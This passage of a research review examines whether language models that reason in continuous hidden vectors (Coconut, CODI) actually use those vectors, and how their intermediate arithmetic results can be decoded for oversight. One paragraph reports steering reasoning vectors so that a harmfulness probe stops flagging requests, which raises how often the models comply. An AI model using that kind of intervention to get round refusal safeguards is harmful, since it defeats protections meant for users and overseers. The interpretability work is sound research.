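| No chain | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| Written chain | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Coconut | 92.8% | 78.6% |
| CoT2 | 98.9% | 85.0% |
| MUX | 99.6% | 88.7% |

The number of thoughts equals the depth of the search, so a model that followed one candidate per thought could not visit every possibility. Suleymanzade and colleagues infer from this that higher accuracy reflects parallel search in the thoughts. But a single pass through a network can also compare several candidates within its layers, regardless of what the thoughts contain. If the models without any chain score above chance, they must already be doing something similar or using a statistical shortcut. As with ProsQA, we can't tell from accuracy where the search takes place. It would be more informative to apply the tests that exposed the shortcut in fine-tuned Coconut to these search models.

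Other methods still need such tests. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mention a 2025 training scheme by Deng and colleagues that is meant to enable superposition in language models, but they did not examine it or the models that Butt and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning.

The best evidence so far of superposition during a search comes from networks of two to four layers, trained from scratch to use continuous thoughts on small graphs. For pretrained models, including the GPT-2 version of Coconut that prompted the idea, no experiment has yet shown both that the thoughts carry several branches forward and that the answer depends on them.

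## Whether the answer depends on the continuous thoughts

Researchers can decode a number from a continuous thought, as from any hidden state, even if the model never uses that number. It therefore makes sense to check whether the model's answer depends on its continuous thoughts before studying what they contain.

A model with continuous thoughts can do better than one that answers immediately for three reasons. Training on written reasoning steps may improve its weights, so that it would answer better even without the thoughts. The thoughts also give the model extra positions to compute at, as pause tokens do. Finally, each pass may build on results stored in the fed-back vectors, which is the only one of the three reasons specific to continuous thoughts.

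### Coconut's own ablations

Hao and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2 that help separate these effects. They trained one with Coconut's staged curriculum but put nothing in place of the deleted steps, and trained another with the same curriculum but with pause tokens in place of the continuous thoughts.

| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8k-Aug | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
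| Questions and answers, with pause tokens | 16.4% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| Curriculum, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Curriculum, pause tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Curriculum, continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |

On ProsQA, Coconut scores 20.3 points higher than the model trained only on questions and answers. The curriculum alone accounts for 18.8 of those points. Pause tokens add 1.1, and continuous thoughts add another 0.4, or two problems out of 500. Hao and colleagues report margins of up to 1.1 points for these scores, so the last two gains may be noise.

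On arithmetic, by contrast, the curriculum adds 5.1 points, pause tokens add another 2.5, and continuous thoughts add another 10.0. More than half of the gain appears only when the model feeds back its own hidden states. Unlike pause tokens, feeding them back also adds sequential passes, but these can help only if the vectors carry useful information from one pass to the next.

The size of this effect depends on how well the version without thoughts is trained. The developers of the earlier method for internalising chains of thought, which removes written steps token by token, reported 30.0% on GSM8k with no thoughts, which would reduce Coconut's lead to 4.1 points. Hao and colleagues suggest that this finer removal schedule and a few other tricks make training easier.

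### Logic problems

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested trained models by inserting the end-of-thought marker after zero to five thoughts and comparing the answer with the one the model gave after all six. For each problem, they recorded how many thoughts the model needed before its answer stopped changing.

On ProsQA, Coconut needed essentially none of its continuous thoughts with either GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, and CODI needed at most 4.0% of them on average. On ProntoQA, no model using continuous thoughts needed more than 0.7% of them. Models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their written steps on the same two test sets.

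The thoughts could still affect the model without changing its answer, for example by making it more confident, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tracked the probability of the final answer. It stayed close to 1 however many thoughts the model had. They also replaced each thought with the average thought at that position from other problems, which keeps what those thoughts have in common but contains nothing specific to the current problem. Accuracy on the two logic sets changed by at most 0.2 points. Similarly, when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the thoughts, fine-tuned models lost at most one point, although small networks trained from scratch did depend on them.

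ProntoQA may also be easier than it looks. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a model can solve every problem in it by always moving to the category that has the most categories or properties below it. In one problem, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. Two links lead on from "vumpus" and only one from "lorpus", so the rule picks "vumpus", which is correct. To follow this rule, a model only has to count how often each word appears. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't show that any model does this, but it would explain how a model could succeed without searching. Hao and colleagues concluded from the high scores of the versions without thoughts that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on either logic set.

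### Arithmetic problems

The same tests gave very different results on GSM8k-Aug:

| Model | Share of thoughts needed for a stable answer | Change in accuracy with average thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69.0% | −26.0 points |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 53.6% | −31.5 points |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 22.5% | −5.8 points |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | −25.0 points |

With GPT-2, Coconut needed about four of its six thoughts on average before its answer settled. Replacing its thoughts with average ones lowered its accuracy by 26.0 points, from 33.1% to about 7%. This is well below the 16.8% scored by a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately, so average thoughts seem to do more than remove information. They may push the model toward wrong answers, for example by making numbers typical of other problems more likely. The drop shows that the answer depends on the thoughts, but it is larger than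 the benefit of their correct content.

Coconut with Llama is the exception. It scored only 5.6 points more than a Llama trained to answer immediately, and it lost almost exactly that much when its thoughts were replaced with average ones. The thoughts therefore affect this model's answers but improve its score only a little.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one thought at a time with a vector of zeros, let the model compute the later thoughts as usual, and counted how often the final answer changed. They tested Coconut and CODI with three base models of up to 4 billion parameters. On arithmetic, several of the models changed 10 to 20% of their answers or more. The rate depended on which thought they replaced, and in several cases it peaked in the middle of the sequence. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and stronger base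 models were less sensitive than weaker ones.

These rates are low compared with the damage from replacing all six thoughts at once. Several thoughts may hold overlapping information, or the model may recompute a lost result from the question. Li and colleagues also removed one thought and read out the answer at each later thought, measuring how much the model's probabilities for the correct answer changed. The strongest influence usually ran from one step to the next in written chains, but often skipped several thoughts in latent chains. In Coconut, it frequently went from an early thought straight to the last. Six thoughts therefore need not correspond to six successive steps of a calculation.

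In a further test, they stopped latent mode early and noted the first thought after which the model answered correctly. The share of arithmetic problems solved at or before a given thought often kept rising up to the sixth. This share can never fall, because a problem still counts as solved if a later thought makes the answer wrong. The rise therefore somewhat overstates the benefit of additional thoughts.

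### One model, three ways to answer

Separately trained models differ in their weights as well as in whether they use continuous thoughts. To remove the difference in weights, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, after continuous thoughts, or after a written chain of thought. Special tokens select the mode, and all three modes share the same training data.

Continuous thoughts made almost no difference on the two logic sets. Coconut scored the same with and without them, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 points. On ProsQA, every model scored 1.4 to 7.2 points lower in the written mode than in the direct mode.

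The next table gives the arithmetic results. The last row comes from an earlier experiment with CODI, from which Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the three-mode design.

| Model | Direct | Continuous thoughts | Written chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |
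| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B (earlier experiment) | 36.7% | 41.6% | 42.1% |

Among Dilgren and Wiegreffe's own models, only CODI with GPT-2 clearly benefited from its continuous thoughts. In the earlier experiment, the thoughts added 4.9 points on GSM8k and much more on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems. On MultiArith, the model scored 67.8% answering directly, 83.3% with continuous thoughts and 80.4% with a written chain of thought.

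Neither experiment establishes why the continuous thoughts lowered the score of CODI with Llama by 2.4 points in one case and raised it by 4.9 in the other. The direct scores are almost identical, so the difference comes from the latent mode, which reached 33.7% in one model and 41.6% in the other. The training data differed, as the earlier model learned from a mixture of school arithmetic and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a separate model for each test set. They also kept the version of each model with the best balance across the three modes, which need not be the version with the best latent reasoning. Their model scored much higher when writing out its steps, at 53.6% against 42.1%, so the two training runs may have favoured different modes. Chance could explain a loss of 2.4 points, or about 32 problems,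 but it is unlikely to explain the whole 7.3-point difference between the two results.

Three-mode training removes one source of confusion, but it also weakens the latent reasoning that the control is meant to measure, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret. Coconut with GPT-2 scored 33.1% when it learned only latent reasoning, but 22.1% in the latent mode of a three-mode model. For CODI with Llama, the score fell from 56.0% to 33.7%.

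Shen and colleagues reported 55.6% for CODI with Llama and 30.9% for a separate model that answered at once, a difference of 24.7 points. In the earlier three-mode experiment, the difference was only 4.9 points. Most of this 19.8-point reduction occurred because the thoughts worked less well, lowering the latent score by 14.0 points. The other 5.8 points came from better direct answers, which training on written steps might explain.

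### General-knowledge questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Coconut on larger models. (This Zhang is not the lead author of *Soft Thinking*.) They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to use five continuous thoughts, then ran them on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. They stored the thoughts for each question and swapped them at random between questions, so that the models had thoughts from the wrong question. For comparison, they did the same with written chains.

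| Model | Own written chain | Swapped chain | Own thoughts | Swapped thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Swapped chains cut accuracy by 19 to 50 points, whereas swapped thoughts cost at most 3.4. The thoughts did have some influence, because between 8% and 23% of the answers changed after the swap. These changes just had little effect on how many answers were right. (The score of 75.2% for Llama 2 is the same as Qwen's and far above Llama 2's own latent score, so it may be a mistake in the table.)

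The experiment is weaker evidence about Coconut in general than it appears from the numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on ProntoQA, where fine-tuned models barely need their thoughts, and then tested them on exam questions from MMLU. This training did not teach the models to use thoughts to recall facts about law or medicine. A model trained with continuous thoughts on MMLU might depend on them more. The comparison with written chains is also unfair, because a chain from another question contains explicit statements, perhaps even the letter of an answer, that can lead the model to a wrong option.

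Zhang and colleagues also altered the reasoning vectors directly. They trained linear probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then changed the vectors just enough for the probe to stop classifying a request as harmful. If the model relied on these vectors, this should have made it more likely to comply. With Llama 3 8B, the change worked for 50% of requests when applied to the written chain and 5% when applied to the continuous thoughts. With Qwen, the rates were much closer, at 11.9% and 9.6%. The two interventions were probably not equally strong, because a written chain usually has far more than five tokens.

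Li and colleagues did train their models on everyday-knowledge questions before testing them on such questions. On CommonsenseQA, removing one thought changed fewer than 10% of the answers in most cases, and most of the questions the models could solve needed only the first few thoughts. The earlier three-mode experiment suggests that this is because writing out the reasoning doesn't help on this task, which leaves continuous thoughts little to replace. Its model scored 67.2% on CommonsenseQA when it answered directly, 66.9% with continuous thoughts and 64.8% with a written chain.

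Li and colleagues studied when a model decides on an answer in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. They selected questions on which the model gave both answers across repeated samples. At the early thoughts, the model's output probabilities already strongly favoured one answer. When the researchers read the thoughts a different way, they found more support for the other answer than the output probabilities showed, and this support dropped sharply only at the last thought. The thoughts may therefore preserve an alternative that the output no longer reflects, but this experiment doesn't test whether the model uses it.

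### Shortcuts in the training data

A model that doesn't use its continuous thoughts to reason may rely on shortcuts, meaning patterns that predict the answer in the training data without any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Coconut's training encourages such shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on a version of MMLU in which option C was correct 75% of the time, then tested it on questions with evenly distributed answers. About 70% of the model's mistakes were choosing C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original data. Overall accuracy fell only slightly.

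They built a stronger shortcut into HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one text. They placed a passage before each question, full of information related to the answer but without stating that the answer was correct. A model trained with these passages scored close to 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without them stayed slightly above 60% in all three cases.

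These results show that a Coconut model can learn a shortcut, but not that continuous thoughts cause it to. Any model could learn to rely on a clue that is always right during training. Zhang and colleagues cite the timing as evidence that continuous thoughts are responsible. The misleading passages accounted for 20% of the model's errors after the first pass through the data, when it still reasoned in words, and nearly 100% after the second, which introduced continuous thoughts. By then, however, the model had also seen the biased data twice. A model that kept reasoning in words for the same number of passes would show which change mattered, but all of their shortcut experiments used Coconut's curriculum. They describe their explanation for the effect as largely speculative.

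### Legal moves in chess

*The Weight of Silence* compares six interventions on the same model, which makes it easier to distinguish the effects of missing information from those of disruption. Its author trained Qwen3-14B on 12,002 chess positions, each with a recommended move and a five-section explanation. A curriculum like Coconut's replaced the first two sections with four continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded legal moves according to their quality and penalised illegal ones. The table gives the number of legal moves in 100 test positions, before and after reinforcement learning.

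| Content of the four thought positions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One fixed vector, averaged over other positions | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of similar magnitude | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

The fixed vector and the random vectors contain nothing about the board, yet the model played as many legal moves with them as with its own thoughts. A repeat of the test after reinforcement learning, using 1,000 positions, gave the same result for these two conditions. It also confirmed that removing the thoughts or replacing them with padding slightly harms performance.

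Zeros must cause the collapse because they are unlike any input the model was trained on. Missing information can't explain it, since random vectors are just as uninformative. The same effect could explain some of the changed answers that Li and colleagues found after zeroing a thought. The test with average thoughts is therefore more informative for arithmetic, though it has its own bias.

Reinforcement learning made the chess model somewhat more robust to having its thoughts replaced with zeros. However, the model had little need for its thoughts, because after the four thoughts it still wrote the other three sections of its explanation and could do any remaining reasoning in words. When the curriculum replaced a third section, legal moves fell to 19 and the author stopped the training. The model also chose the chess engine's preferred move in only 9 to 10% of positions at every stage,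 about as often as a random legal move would. The experiment therefore tests whether thoughts help a model follow the rules, not whether they help it calculate ahead.

### Which tasks need the thoughts

Arithmetic is the only one of these tasks where pretrained models have clearly been shown to need the content of their continuous thoughts. It is also the task where writing out the steps helps most. In the three-mode models, writing out the steps raised the score on GSM8k-Aug by 9 to 30 points over answering directly, but lowered it on ProsQA.

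On ProntoQA and ProsQA, fine-tuned models learn from the curriculum to answer without their continuous thoughts. The evidence on general knowledge and chess is weaker, because the models tested on general-knowledge exam questions had been trained on a different task and the chess model could still reason in words. Neither set of results gives reason to think that the thoughts contain the reasoning behind the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tried to decode the thoughts only on arithmetic.

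## Recovering intermediate results in arithmetic problems

*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) investigates where a CODI model stores the intermediate results of arithmetic problems and whether its final answer depends on them. In a problem of this kind, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, each current member then recruits 2 more people, and the model must give the new size of the team. The written solution is 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24, so the intermediate results are 8 and 16.

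The study was a short research sprint at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. The same group ran the earlier three-mode experiment with CODI. They again used Llama-3.2-1B, and made 1,000 test problems by filling 20 three-step templates with numbers from 1 to 10. The model solved 55% of the problems.

### Where the 8 and the 16 appear

When Cywinski and colleagues projected the continuous thoughts onto the vocabulary, the 8 stood out at the third thought and the 16 at the fifth. The same two positions held the intermediate results across the whole test set. The other thoughts mostly projected to tokens with low probability and no obvious meaning. The final answer, 24, didn't appear in any of the thoughts, which makes sense because CODI's written training chains leave out the last step.

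Ending latent mode early gave a matching result. Accuracy rose sharply with the fifth thought and peaked there, so the sixth added nothing on these problems.

The two intermediate results had a high probability even on problems that the model got wrong. Cywinski and colleagues also found signs of the intermediate results and the final answer in the hidden states over the question, before latent mode began. The model can therefore do part of the calculation without any latent thoughts, and the 8 and the 16 might have been copies that it never used.

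### Replacing one result with another

To test this, Cywinski and colleagues replaced one thought at a time with an average of thoughts from other problems. Averaging keeps what the problems have in common, so if they all have 16 as their second result, the average should still represent 16 but little else about any one problem.

At the third and fifth thoughts, an average from problems with the same intermediate results left accuracy unchanged. An average from problems with different results lowered it notably. At the other positions, neither replacement made a difference. Even random vectors did no harm in the last two positions, after the fifth thought. (There are seven latent vectors in total, because the pass that takes in the sixth thought produces one more.)

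A drop in accuracy could mean only that the replacement disrupted the model, so Cywinski and colleagues checked whether the model gave the specific wrong answer they expected. Suppose the fifth thought in the team problem is replaced with an average from problems whose second result is 20. If the model adds the number in that thought to 8, it should answer 28.

When the average replaced the thought, the model fairly often gave the answer this account predicts. It gave that answer much less often when a random vector replaced the thought, and almost never when nothing was replaced. The replacement also worked when the average came from different templates. This result is more convincing, because problems from the same template share wording and structure as well as a number.

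The model still did not give the predicted answer very often. Cywinski and colleagues point out that they changed only one vector, while the question still supported the original answer. The model could recover the 16 from the question or combine the conflicting information in some other way. The experiment is good evidence that the fifth thought causally affects the answer through the number it holds, but it also indicates that this thought is only one of several routes to the answer.

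### Hiding the numbers in the question

The next experiment prevented the model from using the specific numbers in the question. For each template, Cywinski and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over 50 versions with different numbers. The average still represents a problem about a team that recruits members, but not the specific numbers 3, 5 and 2. When this average replaced the question's original activations, the model almost never answered correctly.

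They then put thoughts back in while leaving the question blurred:

| Thoughts restored | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | close to 0% |
| The problem's own thoughts | about 20% |
| Average from problems with the same intermediate results | about 20% |
| Average from problems with different intermediate results | no recovery |
| (For comparison: intact question and thoughts) | 55% |

The thoughts from the problem itself worked no better than the average, which retained almost nothing about the problem except its intermediate results. Those results therefore seem to account for all the useful content of the thoughts on this task.

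The thoughts alone were also far from enough for most problems, since 20% is little more than a third of the model's normal accuracy. Part of the gap may come from the problems themselves. The last step of the team problem adds two intermediate results, but if another template's last step needs a number from the question, the thoughts alone can't provide it. The model may also handle a blurred question badly because it is an unusual input.

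These are the most direct demonstrations so far that a pretrained model uses particular numbers stored in its continuous thoughts. They depend heavily on the fixed templates. Because of these templates, the researchers knew in advance how many results to look for and could average over sets of problems with the same structure, whereas ordinary test problems aren't grouped this way.

### Searching for a known solution

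Dilgren and Wiegreffe wanted a method that would work on all of GSM8k-Aug, whose problems vary in structure. Their first algorithm, backtracking, takes a correct written solution and checks whether its numbers appear in the thoughts in a possible order.

Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. For Coconut with GPT-2, the vocabulary projections include these tokens:

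| Latent vector | Notable tokens among the ten most probable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | an end-of-text marker, "whereas" |
| 4 | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 7 | 70 |

The algorithm starts from the answer, 70, and looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions. It then looks for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. If every number appears among the top ten tokens in an order that would allow the calculation, the algorithm counts the solution as found. It ignores the plus and times signs because the models rarely represent them in a form that projection can detect.

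Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search on the 1,194 test problems whose reference solution ends in the correct answer. For Coconut with GPT-2, the search found the reference solution in 54% of the problems that the model answered correctly. Many problems have several valid solutions, and searching for a larger set of them, with a median of five per problem, raised the figure to 65%. It rose to 93% when the search also accepted operands that appeared in the question but not in the thoughts.

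The last rule matters even more for the other three models (Coconut with Llama and both versions of CODI), which reached 65 to 71% with it and 8 to 17% without it. These models tend to store results but not the numbers that go into them. In one problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day for 30 days, and 4 yogurts cost $5. In CODI with GPT-2, 60 (yogurts) appears at the first thought and 15 (packs of four) at the third, but 2, 30 and 4 do not appear.

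This is reasonable, since a model can read the operands from the question whenever it needs them. But it makes the 93% less impressive, because for a two-step problem that uses only numbers from the question and one intermediate result, the algorithm only has to find that result in any of several lists of ten tokens.

To check whether the lists were so long that almost any solution would fit, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions borrowed from other problems. For each problem they tried five with the right number of steps, and they found at least one in only 2 to 8% of cases. The length of the lists therefore doesn't explain the match with the correct solution. Borrowed solutions are probably harder to find, though, because their answers and operands usually have nothing to do with the question. A stricter test would be to combine the question's own numbers in the wrong way and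 see how often the search finds those results.

The search can also miss a solution that the model used. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The reference solution finds that Monic has 36 crabs, adds Bo's 40 to get 76, then finds that Rani has 46 and adds that to get a total of 122. Coconut's thoughts contained 36 and 46 but not 76. The model seems to have added 36, 46 and 40 in a single step, which is valid but wasn't among the known solutions. The search also has trouble with percentages and with numbers that take more than one token.

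Solutions to longer problems were harder to recover. Between two-step and five-step problems, the share of correct answers with a recoverable solution fell from 99% to 38% for Coconut with GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI with GPT-2. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) likewise found, in a different kind of arithmetic task, that CODI keeps only the last one or two intermediate results of longer chains.

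When the models answered incorrectly, the search still found a correct solution in 24 to 36% of cases. In one of these problems, Bailey starts with some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The correct steps for finding the starting amount are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut with GPT-2 had 40 at its second thought but answered 140, as if it had added 40 instead of subtracting it. 60 was only sixth on its list of possible answers, but that was enough for the search to count the correct solution as found.

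This is a good reason to treat backtracking as evidence that a solution is present in the thoughts, but not that the model uses it. Another is that the solutions of Coconut with Llama are about as easy to find as CODI's under the most generous rule, yet its answers depend much less on its thoughts.

### Reconstructing a solution without knowing it

Backtracking searches for a known correct solution, so it can't explain how a model arrived at a wrong answer, and it wouldn't help an overseer who doesn't know the solution. The second algorithm, forward chaining, proposes a solution from the projections and then tests it by editing the question.

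Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded for counting. The correct total is 390, and CODI with Llama gets it right. The highest-ranked whole number at the third thought is 17, so the algorithm looks for ways to make 17 from the numbers available. It finds two:

22 − 5 = 17

5 + 22 − 10 = 17

Three edited versions of the question distinguish between them:

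| Edit to the question | If the step is 22 − 5 | If the step is 5 + 22 − 10 | Number decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The decoded number changes as 22 − 5 predicts. This candidate does not use the 10, so the algorithm replaces the third edit with another change to the 22. The step passes all three of its tests, while the other candidate passes one. The algorithm also confirms 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth thought, with three tests passed, and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer, with two. It then works backwards from the answer and joins the confirmed steps into a solution.

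A solution counts as verified only if each of its steps passes the required number of tests. For Coconut with GPT-2, 93% of correct answers were verified when each step had to pass one test out of three, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. Requiring only one pass is too lenient, since 5 + 22 − 10 would have met that standard, though the algorithm's preference for simpler steps makes such mistakes less common. Requiring all three is too strict, because it rejects a step whenever the model miscalculates an edited problem. For example, when the problem is edited so that Izzy has 6 fewer medals instead of 5, the fifth thought projects most strongly to 40 instead of 38, and the model answers 400.

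Verified solutions were much rarer among wrong answers than correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points for Coconut with GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps on these problems and is more likely to miscalculate as a result. Alternatively, harder problems could cause both the errors and the missing steps. Either way, an overseer who doesn't know the correct answer could treat the lack of a verifiable solution as a warning sign.

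Model size made little difference for CODI, whose rates changed by at most 8 points between GPT-2 and Llama. Coconut's rate was up to 49 points lower with Llama than with GPT-2. Since this model depends little on its thoughts, they may have contained less reasoning to decode.

All these figures come from 460 problems, about a third of the test set. The algorithm needs every number in the question and the solution to be different, or it can't identify which one to edit, and each number must fit into a single token. It also needs a short list of possible operations, and each step must depend on at least one number in the question. The algorithm would not work on a task whose intermediate results are all "true" or "false".

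Editing the question shows that the decoded 17 depends on the 22 and the 5 as expected, but not that the answer depends on the decoded 17, because the edit changes everything the model computes from the question. In the medals problem, 39 is already the top-ranked whole number at the second thought, one position before the 17 it is supposed to come from. It changes to 41, as it should, when Ali's 22 medals become 23. The algorithm couldn't account for this early 39, but 22 + 22 − 5 would give it. The model may therefore have worked out the sum directly from the question, in which case it didn't calculate 17, 39 and 390 in that order.

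Dilgren and Wiegreffe claim only that forward chaining gives a plausible hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. They argue that such a hypothesis can still be useful, just as written chains of thought are useful even though they don't always reflect a model's actual reasoning.

### Storage and computation in alternate thoughts

In the team problem, only the third and fifth thoughts were readable. In *Scratchpad Thinking*, Goyal, Peters and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for this kind of pattern. They studied CODI with GPT-2 and concluded that it alternates between storing numbers at even-numbered steps and calculating with them at odd-numbered ones.

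Part of their evidence is causal. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to find features that represent numbers. Interfering with these features did the most damage at the storage steps. When they forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the computation steps. We would expect both results if the two kinds of step did different jobs.

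Cywinski and colleagues consider their findings largely consistent with this account, but the positions are hard to match. If the count starts at zero, the third and fifth thoughts are steps 2 and 4, which would be storage steps. If it starts at one, they are computation steps. The readable number could be a result the model has just computed or one it is storing for later, and projection can't distinguish between the two.

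The alternation doesn't seem to be a general feature of latent reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar pattern in CODI with GPT-2, but not in Coconut. In CODI with Llama, some thoughts contained intermediate results and others didn't, but the two kinds didn't clearly alternate.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether such patterns depend on continuous thoughts. They trained several versions of GPT-2 on arithmetic, including one with Coconut's curriculum and pause tokens. They then projected the hidden states at the thought positions onto the vocabulary and counted how often this produced an intermediate result from the written solution.

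The pause-token model had more matches than CODI overall, although it solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with 41.8% for CODI. Alternation also appeared in Coconut and even in a model trained only on written chains, without any thought positions. Untrained GPT-2 had almost no matches. With Llama, CODI's strict alternation disappeared.

A pause-token model can calculate an intermediate result at one position, and later positions can access it through attention, so we should expect to be able to decode the result there. Decoding a 16 therefore does not by itself show that the feedback loop carried the 16 from one pass to the next. If models trained without CODI's method also show the alternation, it cannot be attributed to that method.

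The patching results hold up better. Aswal and colleagues also copied hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on another with a different answer. With GPT-2, copying the states at every thought position moved the output most of the way towards the first problem's answer for both Coconut and CODI. Copying a single thought had a much smaller effect. With Llama, copying all the thoughts still worked well for CODI but had almost no effect for Coconut.

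## Harder cases and other methods for reading continuous thoughts

School arithmetic suits vocabulary projection unusually well. Projection can show only single tokens, and an intermediate result such as 16 is usually one token. The problems in GSM8k-Aug are also short, and solutions were harder to recover from the longer ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which may be why their thoughts contain the steps of such solutions. Cywinski and colleagues studied a small model that had learned only mathematics, and they think more advanced latent reasoners may be much harder to interpret.

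### Long chains of multiplication

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* tests CODI on chains of up to 31 steps. The model gets a list of numbers. Each step multiplies the running result by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 12, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the second gives 5 × 12 + 1 = 61, which leaves 11. The task keeps the advantage of arithmetic that every result has its own token, here a whole number below 50, while allowing much longer chains. Liang and Pan used a small three-layer network with six continuous thoughts.

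On two-step problems, they could decode the intermediate result (the 5 in the example) at all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. To test which thoughts affected the answer, they paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results, and copied the hidden state at one position from one run to the other. Copying it at the marker that begins latent mode switched the answer to the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 80.1% at the first thought and 71.5% at the second, but only 0.5% at the fifth and zero at the sixth. Changing the intermediate result in the last two thoughts had almost no effect even though it could be decoded there, probably because the model could get it from earlier thoughts.

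The high rate at the begin marker suggests that the model computes the first step before it feeds back any hidden state. A linear probe could also read that step's result there, after the second layer. The last input reaches the answer position directly, where the model combines it with the stored result. On two-step problems, the continuous thoughts therefore seem to store a result more than they compute one.

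With three steps, both intermediate results usually appeared in the right order, though in some runs only the second did. With four or more steps, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two. In a seven-step problem, for example, they found the results of the fifth and sixth steps. With 31 steps, neither varying the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 nor adding layers made the earlier results decodable.

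### Why the early results can disappear

Liang and Pan argue that the model can often do without the early results. If an input is 10, the product leaves a remainder of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 when divided by 50, leaving only five possible running results instead of fifty. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge results in this way. With a prime number such as 41 in place of 50, no input merges results, so the model has to track the exact running result throughout. Even the late results then disappeared from the thoughts.

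They then replaced multiplication with arbitrary lookup tables, some of which mapped different inputs to the same output. On five-step problems, all the intermediate results appeared when every table did this. Only the late results appeared when some tables did, and no reliable sequence appeared when none did. CODI's intermediate results therefore don't stop being readable at a fixed problem length.

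The accuracy figures complicate this account. They are averages over problems with up to 32 inputs:

| Divisor | Answering at once | CODI | Written chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100.0% |
| 46 (2 × 23) | 5.9% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 48 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3) | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| 50 (2 × 5 × 5) | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100.0% |

With 41, CODI almost always gets the answer wrong, so the results are probably missing because the model hasn't learned the task, not because the tools failed to read successful reasoning. With 50, the late results are readable, but CODI is still wrong more than half the time.

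The row for 46 also suggests that the theory needs refining. CODI does badly with 46, even though about half of the possible inputs share a factor with it. The first even input merges results that differ by 23, which leaves 23 possibilities, but further even inputs merge nothing more. With 48, repeated even inputs keep reducing the number of possibilities. CODI's performance probably depends on how much it still has to remember, which the number of steps since the last merger only roughly indicates.

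### Distance from the token embeddings

Researchers can also study continuous thoughts by comparing their positions with those of vectors they already understand. Zhang and colleagues compared Coconut's thoughts in Llama 3 8B with the model's token embeddings. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce the vectors to three dimensions. The thoughts lay far from the embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that thoughts encode little that anyone can interpret directly.

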